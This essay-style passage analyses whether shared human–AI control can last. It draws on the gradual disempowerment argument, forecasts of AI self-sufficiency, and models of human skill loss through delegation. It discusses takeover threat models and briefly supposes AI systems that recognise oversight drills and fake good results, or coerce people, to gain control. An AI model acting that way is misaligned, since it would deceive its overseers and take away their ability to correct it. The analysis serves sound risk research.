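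An institution could test its stability by creating small disturbances on purpose and measuring how long it takes to recover. A hospital might switch off its diagnostic AI for one day every three months and record how long the doctors take to clear the backlog. If this took two days in the first year and nine in the fifth, the doctors' ability to take over would be declining, even if every ordinary day went smoothly. A court could insert errors into AI-drafted rulings, count how many the judges catch before the drafts are corrected, and see how quickly their detection rate recovers after they are retrained. A regulator could track how long companies take to restore human approvals after a lapse.

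Another thing to track is how hard it would be to go back. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. One survey can't show a trend, but if answers to the same questions rose each year, the company would find it increasingly hard to do without the agents when something went wrong.

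Outsiders can use such measurements only if they can see them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled everything. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has also promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but this depends on company policy, so outsiders could lose it when they most need it.

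Drills are also less reliable when the AI systems can recognise them. A system seeking more control might perform perfectly during them, or make the humans look more capable than they were. Testers would have to vary the drills and keep some secret from the AI.

A warning also has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it. Two years' notice would be ample for a hospital, but too short for governments that needed thirteen years to agree on a treaty. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what they would do after a bad result. For example, a law might say that if judges catch fewer than 70% of planted errors, courts must stop giving AI new kinds of cases until the rate recovers. Governments would then argue over whether 70% is the right figure before the emergency.

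## The argument that shared control between humans and AI cannot last

Warning signs help only if people can act on them, and an argument about competition seems to show that people who share control with AI can't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), although they think people can still intervene. In their account, people lose control because companies, governments and individuals keep choosing machines over people, one task at a time and for ordinary reasons. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems plot to seize power.

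The part of their reasoning that bears on stability comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly everything that humans do.
2. Companies, governments and others that remove humans gain an advantage over those that don't.
3. Society has served people largely because it needed them.
4. No force of equal strength pushes back.
5. Therefore shared control is not an attractor. If the human share of decisions falls, nothing brings it back.

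All four premises are open to dispute. Even if they are all true, they don't show that shared control will end soon, or that it must end at all.

### How people would lose their share

Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would mostly stop going to workers. Strikes would lose their force because employers could use AI instead, and boycotts would lose theirs because human customers would make up a smaller share of companies' sales.

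Culture has depended on people too. A belief system that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other developers' models now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

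Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens.

These systems may not keep each other in check. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can buy things again, but the government, which once depended on their taxes, now supports them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have to rely on the government's goodwill just when it has less need of them.

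### How long AI will need people

AI systems can't yet run a mine or repair a power station by themselves, and their need for people gives people bargaining power. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated how long this will last. Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI that controls enough factories, mines and robots to keep itself running, and increase its numbers, if every human died. She thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

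Lee's main reason was that robots take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had seen delivery robots working well on a university campus and written that they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. A useful robot has to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and nobody will buy one whose elbow motor wears out every week. Even after someone built a prototype with human abilities, Lee expected it to take another ten to twenty years before there were hundreds of millions of such robots. Much practical knowledge is also unwritten. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

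Cotra suspected that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Chip factories can't keep up with demand, which gives companies a strong reason to train AI on what their workers know. AI might also learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, as people do, or find a way to do without humanoid robots, such as building tiny self-replicating machines modelled on living cells.

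The large gap between their dates matters less for shared control than it seems. Lee accepted that AI could, in theory, run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. People would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He hoped they wouldn't tolerate this, but the example shows that AI could depend on people who no longer decide anything, much as lords depended on their serfs for centuries.

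AI's dependence on people gives them a bargaining position if they can act together. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Those people could shut the AI down by stopping work, though they would be hard to organise. If AI needed only a thousand people, it could look for a thousand willing people or coerce a thousand unwilling ones. So people could lose their share of control well before premise 1 was completely true, even if Lee is right about the dates.

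### When removing people doesn't pay

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI will change society gradually even if the technology improves fast. They compare it to electricity. In their original essay, they expected the effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages that a technology goes through, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds a code editor on it, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and only later do people change how they work more broadly.

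Some of their evidence comes from medicine. In a survey of American doctors, about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are old for AI, but the reasons for caution don't depend on them. Doctors can still be sued for malpractice, and their profession has codes of conduct. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that many such limits lie outside the AI, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

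*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar complaint about forecasts of rapid change. Companies have to deal with court cases, regulations and old computer systems, and the essay objects to people who dismiss these obstacles with a remark about "competitive pressures".

This is a good objection to anyone who expects people to lose control next year, but it is weaker against premise 2, because a small or slow advantage is still an advantage. It also mixes two kinds of obstacle. Malpractice law punishes a hospital that drops its doctors too soon, which gives the hospital a reason to bring them back. Old software and old habits only slow change down, including any change back, so a hospital that took fifteen years to drop its doctors might need just as long to rebuild its medical staff.

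Most of the case for slow change is therefore about how long shared control would last, not whether it would recover if disrupted. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this. They say that their framework may eventually need revising, but that no one can usefully predict that far ahead now. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people read it, but it isn't evidence that institutions such as hospitals will change faster.

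Joe Carlsmith, who spoke at the first workshop on civilisational equilibria, offers a different way to resist premise 2. He accepts that humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers in the long run, but he distinguishes who does the work from whose values it serves. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. People could likewise lose every job and still decide which goals the AI systems pursue. A company that gains by replacing its staff with AI wouldn't obviously gain by also replacing its owners' aims with an AI's.

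The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that good values are not a competitive disadvantage. If a ruthless rival finds a strategy that works, someone with better values can copy it and use the gains for better ends. Carlsmith doubts that this is always true, because decent people stop to reflect, have fragile bodies to protect, and may refuse to lie or exploit anyone. His hardest case is a kind of agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so anyone who held back because they wanted to live in the galaxy would fall behind.

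Ownership may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Newcomers, human or artificial, could similarly become more powerful than the owners of AI companies.

### What keeps governments on people's side

Premise 3 seems too cynical at first, because rich democracies spend huge sums on pensioners who will never work again, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. Voting, law and decency seem to protect people even when their work isn't needed.

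Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are protected both by voting and, less visibly, by doing nearly all the work, including the work of governing. Pensioners are a poor test of what would happen without the second protection, because they used to work, their children still do, and the officials who pay their pensions expect to retire too.

Oil-rich countries come closer to testing the premise, and not all of them support it. Norway gets a large income from oil and gas and is still a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before anyone found the oil, and it still relies on Norwegians to work as police, soldiers and tax inspectors. So a government may go on serving people after it stops needing most of their money, but nobody has seen what happens when a government doesn't need its people for anything.

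States may also go on needing human officials. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions. According to the summary in the Knight Institute's *Occasional Papers*, AGI doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If that is right, governments would stay more dependent on people than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But it matters what those people do, because officials who only sign what an AI has drafted would be in the position of Kokotajlo's child king.

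Even if premise 3 is true, rights might outlast the need that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. If rights can take that long to develop, they might also fade slowly. But they might not, because a government can quickly cancel rights that took decades to win.

### Forces that people could supply

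People can push back deliberately, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest doing so through laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human participation, and social norms against giving AI too much autonomy. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be "mostly" stopgaps. The more value such a measure gives up, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't.

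A restoring force must be stronger than the advantage it opposes. Suppose that companies with human reviewers have 99% of a market, and that companies without them grow faster by 10 percentage points a year. A tax that slows the second group's growth by 12 points would be a restoring force, because the companies with reviewers would then win back customers each year.

But the companies without reviewers could lobby against the tax, and they would have more money to do so as they grew. Suppose the tax slows them by 12 points multiplied by the market share of companies with reviewers. When that share is 99%, the tax slows them by 11.9 points and still works. At 80%, it slows them by only 9.6 points, which is less than their advantage, so human review keeps declining and the tax gets weaker every year. The tax would therefore succeed only if it passed while companies with reviewers still held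 more than about 83% of the market.

Lobbying doesn't always succeed. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Many governments still ended up taxing cigarettes heavily and banning most advertising, and smoking fell. But the main international treaty on tobacco only came into force in 2005, more than fifty years after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. During a delay that long, AI systems could themselves get better at lobbying, which cigarettes could not.

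Competition between countries is harder to deal with because no world government can tax them all. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition. In an arms race, every side would prefer that nobody built the extra weapons, so an agreement would leave them all better off if each could trust the others to keep it. The other kind involves "locusts", agents that would turn down such an agreement because they want to consume and expand. Other people would have to stop locusts from arising or contain them by force.

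Most governments and companies that cut back on human oversight over the next few decades will probably do so because they fear falling behind. If so, theirs is a race that an agreement can end. They might still fail to agree, since checking whether humans really make the decisions in a rival's ministry is much harder than counting its missiles. But premise 4 would then be a prediction that people will fail to cooperate, and it would need evidence about cooperation as well as about AI.

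### What "soon" would require

If all four premises are true, shared control has no restoring force, and the human share of decisions will tend to fall. How quickly it will fall doesn't follow from the premises, because premise 2 doesn't specify how large the advantage of removing people is.

The market example shows how much this matters. If there is no tax, and s is the difference between the two growth rates, the time until companies without reviewers have half the market is

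T = ln(99)/s, or about 4.6/s.

| Growth advantage without reviewers | Years until half the market has no reviewers |
|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 460 |
| 5 points a year | 92 |
| 10 points a year | 46 |
| 50 points a year | 9 |

The four premises could be true in every row. In the first row, human review would remain the norm for longer than the United States has existed, although nothing would restore it after a setback. Stopgaps can also cause long delays. With an advantage of 10 points, a steady tax that removed 8 of them would delay the halfway point from 46 years to 230.

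Real companies could change much faster than this, because a firm can copy a rival and dismiss its own reviewers next month without waiting for the rival to outgrow it. The advantage of doing so would also probably grow as AI improved. The conclusion that shared control will end soon therefore needs the further premise that the push to remove people is, or will soon become, strong enough to overcome the obstacles within a few years.

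People who study AI disagree about whether that premise is true. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will play a central part in building better AI, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI that fully builds its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would remove the bottlenecks outside AI, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

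Some people do give dates. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The forecast is open to dispute, but it gives a timescale, which the bare argument lacks. Carlsmith, by contrast, said he was talking about the very long term and left the next hundred years open, so his locusts example is no reason to expect shared control to collapse by 2040.

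England's landowners also show how slowly a group can lose power after its advantage has gone. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but the House of Lords, where landowners were strongly represented, kept its veto over most laws until 1911. The comparison is probably too optimistic about humans facing AI, because the factory owners were no faster or cleverer than the landowners, and many wanted to buy estates and become landowners themselves. Still, anyone who correctly predicted in 1771 that the landowners would lose their dominance would have needed another argument to predict when that would happen.

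### What "inevitably" would require

Showing that shared control must end requires showing that nobody can supply a restoring force in time. This is a much stronger claim than premise 4, which says only that no sufficient force exists. Kulveit and colleagues don't make it. Although they say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, they believe it is currently possible to intervene. The lack of a plan is a good reason to worry and to look for one, but it doesn't prove that every plan would fail, just as Genoa's civil war didn't prove that nobody could design the podestà.

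The argument that competition rules out lasting shared control assumes that whoever enforces the rules protecting human decisions has competitors. On this argument, the enforcer would also work better without humans, so competition would eventually remove them there too. But a world body with no serious rival could keep slow human judges for centuries without being outcompeted.

A body that powerful would be frightening for other reasons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a lot of restraint on competition, but he worries that the restraint could become totalitarian or end learning and experiment. He is also unsure whether people could restrain competition for long enough, since rivalries can arise inside any organisation. A world government that restrained competition too much would be a different kind of failure from the loss of shared control. These worries are strong reasons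 to be careful about what people build to preserve shared control, but they don't show that preserving it is impossible.

The work on lock-in further challenges the claim that shared control must end. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that AI-run institutions could preserve their goals for millions of years, one of those goals could be that humans keep a real share of decisions. Someone who believes that AI could make a dictatorship permanent therefore can't also say that nothing could make shared control last.

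However, the AI systems that enforced the arrangement would have to be stronger than everyone else, and people would depend on them not to change its terms. Some would call this AI control with generous rules. Others would compare it to living under a constitution that no parliament can amend, which restricts what people can decide but leaves them most decisions. Better forecasts of AI progress won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as shared control.

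### "It has lasted, so it is stable"

Optimists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that an arrangement will survive AI because it has survived earlier changes. Workers' share of American income stayed near 60% through electrification, two world wars and the arrival of computers, but the economy needed human labour throughout that time. If premise 1 comes true, the condition that kept the share steady will be gone, and a century of earlier figures will be weak evidence of what follows. The old air traffic control systems are a simpler case. They have lasted because they are difficult to replace, so their survival doesn't show that anyone would rebuild them if they were gone.

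A good recent record can be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over more and more human tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. So if, as Lee expects, machines do 95–99% of many jobs and people do the rest, those people might be well paid only for a while. Anyone who judged the arrangement by their wages would be most confident in it shortly before wages collapsed.

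Culture could mislead people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more expressive than ever, with new tools for making art and sharing knowledge, yet have little influence over the states around them. Human art and writing might likewise flourish while AI systems increasingly determine what most people see.

Tracking whether the economy still needs people would be more informative than tracking wages. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, from the mines to the power plants, and work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems. Repeating this every year would show how quickly AI's dependence on people was shrinking. If the number of people AI needed halved every two years while wages kept rising, wages would be a misleading measure of that dependence.

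## Mathematical models of human dependence on AI

People who hand a kind of work to AI tend to get worse at it, which gives them a reason to hand over more and makes the work harder to take back. In 2026 several groups of researchers modeled this feedback mathematically. In two of their papers, people become dependent on AI and stay dependent, while a third derives conditions under which humans and AI always end up coexisting. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the papers make different assumptions about what determines how much people rely on AI.

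### Two futures for one learner

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and gives some of them to AI. Let H be the person's skill, K the AI's skill and D the share of tasks the person delegates, all between 0 and 1. Practice raises skill and delegation erodes it. The person delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do, and less whenever it does worse. With the settings used in most of the paper's illustrations, the equations are

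dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − 2DH]

dD/dt = 3D(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²].

The terms (1 − H)² and (1 − K)² are the average penalties for the person's errors and the AI's.

Suppose first that a rule fixes D, the share of tasks delegated to the AI. Skill then settles at (1 − D)/(1 + D), whatever its starting level. For example, a trainee who always delegates a fifth of the tasks ends up with 67% of full skill. This is a stable equilibrium in which the person and the AI share the work.

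If the person can choose D, sharing the work is no longer stable. The system has two attractors, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. A saddle lies between them at H = K and D = (1 − K)/(1 + K). The starting points that lead to the saddle form a curve, called a separatrix, that divides the two basins of attraction.

For an AI with a skill of 0.5, the saddle is at a delegation of 33%. Someone exactly as good as the AI who delegates 30% of their tasks will end up doing all of them alone, while someone who delegates 36% will end up unable to do any. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the saddle moves to 11%. A trainee with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 20% of their tasks would therefore have reached full skill with the old AI but will lose all skill with the new one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their equations, better AI never shrinks the low-skill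 basin, and that every starting point lies on the separatrix for some level of AI skill.

Like the flour beetles, a learner who starts near the separatrix may look settled for a while. With K at 0.5, starting a hundred times closer to the separatrix extends that period by about 13 units of time. The equations have no calendar unit, so nobody can convert this into months. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the equations to data, but they explain how someone could, by recording how much people delegate and regularly testing those people without AI.

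In the model, a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI provably does better with it at first, provided they delegate at all, but eventually does worse than they would have without it. The eventual loss may be very small. In the low-skill outcome, the person performs exactly as well as the AI, so the penalty is 0.25 if the AI's skill, K, is 0.5, and 0.0004 if K is 0.98. As AI improves, people become more likely to lose the skill and less likely to notice any harm to their work. The case for keeping the skill then has to rest on something other than performance, such as being able to check the AI or manage without it.

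Even in the low-skill future, people can have some skill. If they learn from the AI's answers as strongly as they forget through disuse, they end up with half the AI's skill, though they still delegate everything.

### When full dependence is the only attractor

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use the same three quantities for a whole population:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

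dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

Here α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's capability and their own, and δ is how strongly they respond to peer pressure. The small number ε is their ability to relearn a skill from nothing.

While K is below 1, there are again two attractors with a saddle between them. As K approaches 1, the saddle moves towards the state of full skill and no delegation. They meet at K = 1, where that state stops being stable, and full dependence is the only attractor for larger K. K = 1 describes an AI as capable as a fully skilled human, so superintelligence would be well above 1. The result follows from the delegation equation, in which every person gains by delegating a bit more once the AI is better than anyone can become. The equation includes no benefit from doing without it.

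Park and colleagues emphasise a different kind of threshold, the value of K at which average capability falls fastest. They put it at about 0.85, after simulating 100 people for 200 steps with random fluctuations. Capability ended above 80% when K was below 0.80 and at about 16% when K was 0.90. But the simulated people all started with roughly 80% capability, delegating about 10% of their tasks. Without the fluctuations, a population that starts with 95% capability and delegates 2% keeps nearly all its capability at K = 0.85. The threshold therefore depends on where people start, and full dependence is not the only attractor at K = 0.85.

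The way K is measured also makes 0.85 hard to interpret as a threshold for society. K is calculated by dividing AI scores by expert scores on four tests, and GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. The simulations don't define how long a step lasts, so we can't tell whether a collapse should be visible by now.

Park and colleagues fitted some parameters to data. They estimated the rate of forgetting from students who scored 17% lower after four sessions with unrestricted AI, and from doctors whose rate of detecting certain growths fell by 21% after twelve weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies. They made similar estimates for GPS users and airline pilots. Each estimate fits one free parameter to one number, so it would have matched any decline. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from fifteen countries, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close,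 but it can't establish that the internet caused the decline, and the data cover a period mostly before modern AI. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

The simulations suggest that regular practice would help. At K = 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final capability from 16% to 31% of full capability, a 92% relative increase. Making them do 40% of tasks without AI raises it to 53%.

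### Reversible in form, permanent in practice

A loss may be reversible in principle but not in practice, because recovery would take more time or effort than people would accept. The appendix to *The enrichment paradox* illustrates this. If ε is zero, a capability that has fallen to zero never returns, even if the AI disappears, because people can learn only by building on skill they already have. If ε is 0.01, the capability does return, but Park and colleagues estimate that regaining half of it takes about 2,000 units of time. They conclude that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

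The distinction is sound, but the figure of 2,000 is much too high for these equations. It equals 1/(αε), which is how long a full recovery would take if learning never got any faster than it was at the very start. In fact learning speeds up as skill comes back. With no delegation and the paper's learning rate of 0.05, the time from zero to half capability is

T = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 92.

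Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues give 77.8 time units, which matches a recovery from 1% to 50% capability. Cutting ε to a tenth adds only about 46 units. At the appendix's baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, people would have to delegate everything for about 150 units to fall from full capability to 1%. In this case, regaining half their capability would take less time than losing nearly all of it.

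Even in the strict version, people who gave up AI could always rebuild their capability, because it shrinks by a fraction of what remains and so never quite reaches zero. Real skills can reach zero, for instance when the last person who has one dies without leaving usable instructions. The strict version therefore fits a lost craft better than a profession that is out of practice.

The delegation equation gives a stronger reason to expect dependence to be permanent. The figure of 92 units assumes that nobody uses AI during the whole recovery. Suppose that an AI with K = 0.90 becomes available again soon after the recovery begins, and people give it 1% of their tasks. Within ten units they are delegating half their tasks, and the recovery stops. They would need about 135 units without AI to become as capable as it is. If K is 1 or more, they can never catch up, so they would have to give up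 the AI permanently. People may find it harder to refuse a useful tool for that long than to relearn their skills.

How hard it would be to recover a lost capability depends on the unit of time, which isn't given. A hospital could manage 92 weeks, which is less than two years, but 92 years is longer than most lives. The learning rate fitted to the school scores is 0.013, and if this is a yearly rate, regaining half of a lost capability would take about 350 years. The equations show how a loss could be mathematically reversible yet permanent in practice, but they don't establish that dependence on AI would be such a loss.

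### A theorem about stable coexistence

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. Its variables describe how well humans and AI agents are doing physically, psychologically and socially, and how far the AI agents have developed. They all change in the direction that most quickly raises a single score, which increases with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and decreases with conflict.

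Chakraborty proves that the system has exactly one equilibrium, and reaches it from every starting point, if the restraining forces are strong enough compared with the mutual benefits. These forces include governance, penalties for conflict and natural limits on growth.

A simplified version with two variables shows why this works. Let h be how well humans are doing and a how well AI is doing, with restraint q and mutual benefit m:

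dh/dt = 1 − qh + ma

da/dt = 1 − qa + mh.

If q is greater than m, both variables settle at 1/(q − m), wherever they start. With m = 1, both end at 1 if q = 2 and at about 0.01 if q = 100. The second equilibrium is just as stable as the first but nearly worthless to both sides. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good equilibria from bad ones, because Chakraborty calls any equilibrium a "coexistence equilibrium", however people fare in it.

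Chakraborty's simulation, a smaller version with four variables, is not globally stable. Of the starting points tried, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side benefited much. Systems that started with more developed AI usually ended in domination. In another set of runs, too much governance prevented domination but reduced an index of coexistence from 0.99 to 0.35. Chakraborty chose the parameters for illustration rather than fitting them to data, and the time units are abstract.

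### Why the answers differ

The crucial assumption is that the score is shared. If AI development creates conflict that harms people, the harm lowers the score and so counts against further development from the start. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, the learner chooses between the person and the AI based only on which performs better now, so the skill the person will lose doesn't affect the choice.

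A shared score isn't enough, because it could have several peaks, each with its own basin of attraction, so Chakraborty's theorem also requires restraint to outweigh mutual benefit. The theorem also treats governance as fixed, so its restraining effect stays equally strong however badly humans are doing. As with the law that still had an effect when nobody was left to enforce it, this assumption makes global stability much easier to prove than to achieve in practice.

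In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, the number of stable equilibria depends on what determines reliance on AI (D). If a rule sets D, there is one stable equilibrium, and if D follows current performance, there are two, divided by a separatrix. Their bleak result therefore applies to people who delegate whenever it improves their immediate results. Institutions can change that incentive. In the same equations, adding a penalty of 0.21 to each delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 no more tempting than one with a skill of 0.5, which moves the separatrix back to its position for the less skilled AI. A hospital might impose such a penalty by making doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. But this would slow the hospital's work, and a rival might not accept the same delay.

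Two other papers use the vocabulary in still other ways. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls a locally stable fixed point "metastable". However, the equations it simulates are linear, and for any fixed level of reliance above zero, the simulated system returns to that point after a shock of any size. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects could make a stable balance between reasoning ability and knowledge disappear or turn into a repeating cycle, but it treats irreversible decline as an open question.

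| Model | What it tracks | Where the system ends up | Fitted to data? | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | One person's skill and reliance on AI | Full skill or full dependence | No | None |
| Park and colleagues | A population's capability and delegation | Either of two states if K is below 1; full dependence otherwise | Some rates, but the simulations use others | Session, week or month in four of the fits; undefined in the simulations |
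| Chakraborty | How well humans and AI are doing | One equilibrium, if restraint is strong enough | No | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Human cognition, data quality and AI capability | One equilibrium for each fixed level of reliance above zero | No | None |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Reasoning ability, knowledge and AI capability | An equilibrium or a cycle, if either exists | No; chosen to match an illustrative life from age 20 to 60 | One year |

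### Skill and political power

A forecast that people will lose a skill is not enough to show that they will lose control, because people can have either skill or power without the other. A defence minister who can't fly a fighter jet can still ground the air force. Britain's handloom weavers lost their livelihoods in the nineteenth century even though they kept their skill.

The delegation equations leave out most of what makes power hard to recover. When D is 1, AI does all the tasks, but D doesn't measure who chose the tasks or who could stop them. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who becomes better than the AI starts taking work back, and nobody forbids it or loses money by allowing it. The AI has no aims of its own, so it doesn't try to make people depend on it. Chakraborty lists strategic behaviour, hidden information and deliberate misrepresentation as still missing from the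 coexistence model, and Park and colleagues leave inequality and the wider economy to later work.

Average skill also doesn't show how skill is distributed. If everyone in a country has 1% of the ability needed to check an AI's legal reasoning, the average is the same as if 1% of people had all of it, but only in the second case can anyone review a ruling, and there are then enough qualified people to staff every court.

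Skill still affects power when a person's authority depends on understanding what the AI has done. A judge who can no longer follow the AI's reasoning may be unable to correct the court's course, even with full legal powers. The models are therefore most useful for studying judges, auditors, safety engineers and others who check AI on everyone's behalf. Because these groups are small, a society could lose meaningful control while most people kept their skills. Their size also makes it feasible to keep them in practice, even if nearly everyone else delegated nearly everything to AI.

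## When a correctable transition is worth as much as an equilibrium

A long transition is useful if people spend it finding errors that a permanent settlement would have preserved. The case for it is similar to the case for keeping judges and auditors in practice, which costs money every year and is worth paying for mainly because one of them may someday catch a serious mistake in time to fix it. But a disaster may come before people finish looking for errors, and they may be giving up decent terms that they could have had at the start.

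### The hovering rocket

An arrangement can last a long time and still be a bad one to stay in, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on its launch pad for years or coast through space for a very long time, but in mid-air it must burn fuel to stay up. The crew could burn just enough to hover, but the rocket would crash when the fuel ran out. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom recommends looking for a sustainable trajectory, a path likely to avoid existential catastrophe (extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), even if every stage along it is temporary.

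This is a good argument against hovering for its own sake, but nothing useful happens on Bostrom's rocket while it hovers. If the crew needed ten minutes to repair a faulty navigation computer, hovering that long might save them, provided they had enough fuel left to escape afterwards. Bostrom also grants that engineers can work out how fast a rocket should burn fuel, whereas nobody knows how to minimise existential risk, and a crew that doesn't yet know how to steer has more reason to hover.

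How much risk a long transition adds depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows the longer the condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a change, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. Building advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. If he was right, a long transition adds fairly little risk, and people can take time to make the step safer.

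In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give reasons to be less patient. They first consider a world where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose that some range of technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, perhaps because people can make dangerous viruses before they can make good vaccines. The total risk is about 18% if people take twenty years to cross this range, and about 10% if they take ten. If they stay within the range forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. In such a world, faster progress either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

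Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on step risks is ambiguous. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress, going half as fast halves the hazard but doubles the years of exposure, so the total hazard is the same. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the square of the speed, perhaps because experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, going half as fast halves the total.

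Even with state risks, speed can be harmful if safeguards don't keep up. In another of their examples, safeguards improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology advances slowly, but none if it advances quickly. Shared control between humans and AI probably resembles this example, because legislatures and courts don't work faster when AI does.

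### What course correction requires

Time is useful in this way only if people notice that something is wrong, some person or group can change it and wants to, and the damage is still reversible when they act.

Suppose a government lets AI systems calculate pensions, and over several years the systems drift into underpaying. If no pensioner can work out what they are owed, nobody may notice. If someone does notice, the pensions office may have no staff who can do the calculations and no other system to switch to. Even if it has both, the finance ministry may prefer not to look into an error that saves it billions. And if the office eventually corrects the error, it can repay the pensioners who are still alive, but it can't help those who died because they couldn't heat their homes.

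A society can therefore have plenty of time and formal authority without being able to correct its course. Officials in the darker ending of *AI 2027* could still give orders, but they didn't know that anything was wrong. Kokotajlo's child king had the formal power to overrule his Vizier, but he would have needed to understand the question first.

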